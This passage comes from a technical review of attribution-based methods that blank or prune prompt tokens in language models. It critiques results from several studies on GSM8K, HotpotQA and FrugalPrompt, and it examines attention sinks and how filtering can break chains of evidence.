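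However, the model's verdict accounts for only part of the 37-point gap between 44.2 and 81.2 percent. The verdict on the most influential word is either relevant or irrelevant. If all versions chose from the same list of words, blanking the most influential word would therefore give the same answer as one of the two versions that use the verdict. Those versions were wrong on 28.3 and 18.8 percent of the questions, so blanking the most influential word could be wrong on at most 47.1 percent, their sum. The reported error is 55.8 percent, so the lists must have differed.

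The likely reason is that the full method has a rule protecting numbers, which Jiang and colleagues mention in another comparison. If so, some of the gap comes from this rule and not from the verdict. The model is also asked a leading question, which includes the claim that numbers are almost always relevant and words such as "the" and "and" are almost always filler. With GPT-5.6 or Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite as the judge, Qwen-3.5-4B reached 82.7 and 83.0 percent, so the method doesn't need the model's own verdict.

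The ranking seems to help, since blanking the most influential irrelevant word beat blanking a random one in all four columns. But on Qwen-3.5-4B's GSM8K problems, blanking a random word gained 3.3 points, compared with 8.9 for the most influential one, so some of the benefit may come from disturbing the model in almost any harmless way.

Another result suggests this. The researchers blanked up to five irrelevant words, one at a time, and counted a problem as solved if any of the answers was right. Qwen-3.5-4B solved 92.1 percent of the GSM8K problems this way and 90.8 percent with five ordinary samples. With ten attempts, ordinary sampling did better, solving 93.9 percent compared with 92.4 percent for blanking.

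### What blanking leaves behind

Blanking doesn't remove all trace of a word. The method sets the word's keys and values to zero only after the model has processed the whole prompt. By then, the hidden states of later prompt tokens may contain information copied from the word, as happened with the comma after "Paris" in an earlier example. The new response can still draw on those copies. Qwen-3.5-9B also has a recurrent memory, which probably keeps some of the word's influence too because it doesn't store separate keys and values for each token.

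The blanked position also still receives attention. A key of zero has a match of zero with every query, which softmax turns into a positive weight. If a head has three other tokens with matches of −3, the blanked position gets 87 percent of the weight and contributes nothing. Blanking can therefore create a new attention sink, which dampens the head's output, or remove an existing one if the blanked token was a sink. Losing sinks may be part of why blanking the 5 percent of prompt tokens with the most attention cut Gemma-3-27B's average accuracy from 78.5 to 67.9 percent. Jiang and colleagues instead attribute the general harm from this rule to the loss of tokens that the model needs.

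If blanking a word has no effect, the model may still have used information from it that was copied to other positions. Hiding the word from every other position while the model reads the prompt would prevent this copying, but attention would then shift to other tokens.

### Pruning low-scoring text

Pruning takes the opposite approach, keeping the text with the highest scores and removing the rest. This is an odd way to fix irrelevant dependence because in the apple problem, for example, an accurate method gives the brother's age a high score, so pruning keeps the sentence that caused the mistake. Pruning may still help if a long context contains many passages that each have only a weak effect, because it can remove them.

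Cohen-Wang and colleagues used AT2 to prune the context on HotpotQA, whose questions require two relevant passages from a larger set. The model first answered with all the passages. AT2 then scored them, and the model answered again with only the highest-scoring few. On 4,000 questions, pruning improved the answers, and pruning with AT2 improved them more than pruning with averaged attention or a surrogate model fitted to 32 ablations. The model also answered much better with only the two relevant passages than with the full set, so the extra passages were making its answers worse.

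However, the scores measure influence on the model's first answer, so if an irrelevant passage led to a wrong answer, AT2 should rank it highly and keep it. The improvement must therefore come from other questions, where the misleading text had less influence than the relevant passages or where AT2's scores missed its influence.

Zhang and colleagues pruned single tokens, again starting with the lowest-scoring, on a benchmark of questions about several Wikipedia passages. The table shows Qwen3-14B's accuracy in percent.

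| Method | 10% pruned | 50% pruned | 95% pruned | 97% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform baseline | 59.0 | 45.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradient norm | 80.5 | 79.6 | 10.1 | 4.2 |
| AtMan | 81.8 | 80.9 | 34.1 | 9.1 |
| AT2 | 82.1 | 81.2 | 36.2 | 9.5 |
| Attention Bias Optimization | 82.3 | 81.7 | 51.2 | 15.6 |

Scores hardly fell as pruning increased from 10 to 50 percent of the tokens, and most methods did about equally well in this range. Attention Bias Optimization stood out only under extreme pruning, scoring 51.2 percent with 95 percent of the tokens removed, compared with 36.2 percent for AT2. Its own score had dropped by more than 30 points by then, so even the best ranking removed text that the model needed. Because the results don't include a score for the complete prompt, they can't show whether light pruning improves on it.

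Pruning with Zhang and colleagues' method would take far more time than it saves on a single question, although they suggest that pruning could make models faster. The method needs a target answer and at least 50 optimisation steps on the full prompt before it can rank anything. If the target is the correct answer, the scores can favour evidence that the model wouldn't have found by itself.

### Scores from a different model

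Pruning saves computation only if the scores are cheap and available before the model answers. Raiyan, Ishmam and colleagues (2025), in *FRUGALPROMPT*, got them from BERT, with 110 million parameters, and sent the shortened prompt to a much larger model. They used two attribution methods. GlobEnc combines attention rollout with the lengths of vectors, and DecompX splits hidden states by source. These are the results for Llama-3 70B, in percent:

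| Tokens kept | Film sentiment, GlobEnc | Film sentiment, DecompX | Common-sense questions, GlobEnc | Common-sense questions, DecompX | Maths, GlobEnc | Maths, DecompX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95.3 | 95.3 | 87.4 | 87.4 | 91.9 | 91.9 |
| 80% | 94.8 | 94.9 | 86.2 | 83.9 | 66.9 | 81.8 |
| 60% | 94.3 | 89.1 | 83.8 | 79.7 | 36.2 | 58.7 |
| 50% | 93.8 | 83.9 | 81.6 | 77.0 | 23.1 | 40.9 |

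A film review usually expresses its opinion more than once, so half of its words are often enough to classify it. Removing one number or a word such as "remaining" may make a maths problem unsolvable. When random pruning kept 80 percent of the tokens, OpenAI's o3-mini still classified about 95 percent of the reviews correctly but solved only 37 percent of the maths problems. It solved 72 percent with the 80 percent of tokens that GlobEnc ranked highest, so the ranking did protect some of the important tokens.

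DecompX did worse than random selection on film reviews. With half of the tokens kept, o3-mini classified 64.1 percent of the reviews correctly when DecompX selected the tokens and 89.3 percent when they were selected at random. DecompX's scores may describe BERT accurately, but they were poor at identifying the tokens o3-mini needed. Raiyan and colleagues acknowledge that they never checked whether BERT's scores match the effect of deleting tokens on the larger models.

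They also offer a mathematical account of why heavy pruning fails. If deleting token $i$ alone does harm of at most $C s_i$, where $s_i$ is its score, and each pair of deleted tokens adds at most $\gamma$, then deleting a set $D$ of $q$ tokens does harm of at most

$$C \sum_{i \in D} s_i + \frac{\gamma}{2}\, q(q-1).$$

Pruning the lowest scores minimises the first term. The second grows with the number of pairs of deleted tokens, from 4,950 pairs for 100 tokens to 19,900 for 200, and no ranking can reduce it. This fits the steep decline in maths, but Raiyan and colleagues didn't estimate $C$ or $\gamma$, so the bound can't predict how much text is safe to remove. They advise against the method for prompts in which every constraint matters. For example, pruning could delete the "not" from an instruction and reverse its meaning.

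### Losing the sentence that connects the evidence

Removing whole sentences avoids broken grammar, but it can still break a chain of facts. *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (Candussio, 2026) filtered contexts with a modified version of MIRAGE, which applies PECoRe's comparison to retrieved documents. The filter used Phi-3-mini's gradients to find the most influential context words and kept only the sentences that contained at least one of them.

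One question was about the nationality of James Henry Miller's wife. In the full context, Miller performed as Ewan MacColl, and the American singer Peggy Seeger was married to MacColl. The filter removed the link between Miller and Seeger. In another case, the question was which of two mines was more valuable, and the filter removed the only sentence about one of them. The model then correctly replied that the context didn't contain enough information.

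The test questions came from HotpotQA, and each had two possible answers. The context contained only the relevant passages, so filtering could not help much. A model gave a first answer, commented on it, and then made a final choice. The table compares accuracy in percent with the full and the filtered context. "Comparison" questions ask about two separate things, and "bridge" questions require the model to link two facts.

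| Questions and answer | Phi-3-mini | Phi-3-medium | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison, first answer | 53.4 → 54.9 | 50.0 → 46.4 | 48.3 → 48.2 |
| Comparison, final answer | 80.7 → 67.0 | 89.5 → 83.0 | 87.2 → 78.5 |
| Bridge, first answer | 52.1 → 9.7 | 56.0 → 10.1 | 49.8 → 7.4 |
| Bridge, final answer | 87.9 → 96.1 | 90.2 → 94.7 | 91.9 → 93.8 |

Filtering clearly hurt the final answers to comparison questions. The bridge results are strange. Candussio attributes the collapse of the first answers to missing links, but a model without the information it needs should still guess right about half the time. An accuracy below 11 percent means the models were systematically choosing the wrong option.

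This also undermines the apparent improvement in the final answers. The worked examples in the prompt showed a wrong first answer being overturned. With only two options, Phi-3-mini would score 90.3 percent if it imitated those examples and always rejected its first answer, without using the context. The bridge results are therefore weak evidence that filtering helps.

Pruning may also remove both copies of a repeated figure, because an ablation method may score each copy near zero. Removing text in stages and recomputing the scores after each stage would prevent this. Once the first copy is gone, deleting the second changes the answer, so its score rises.
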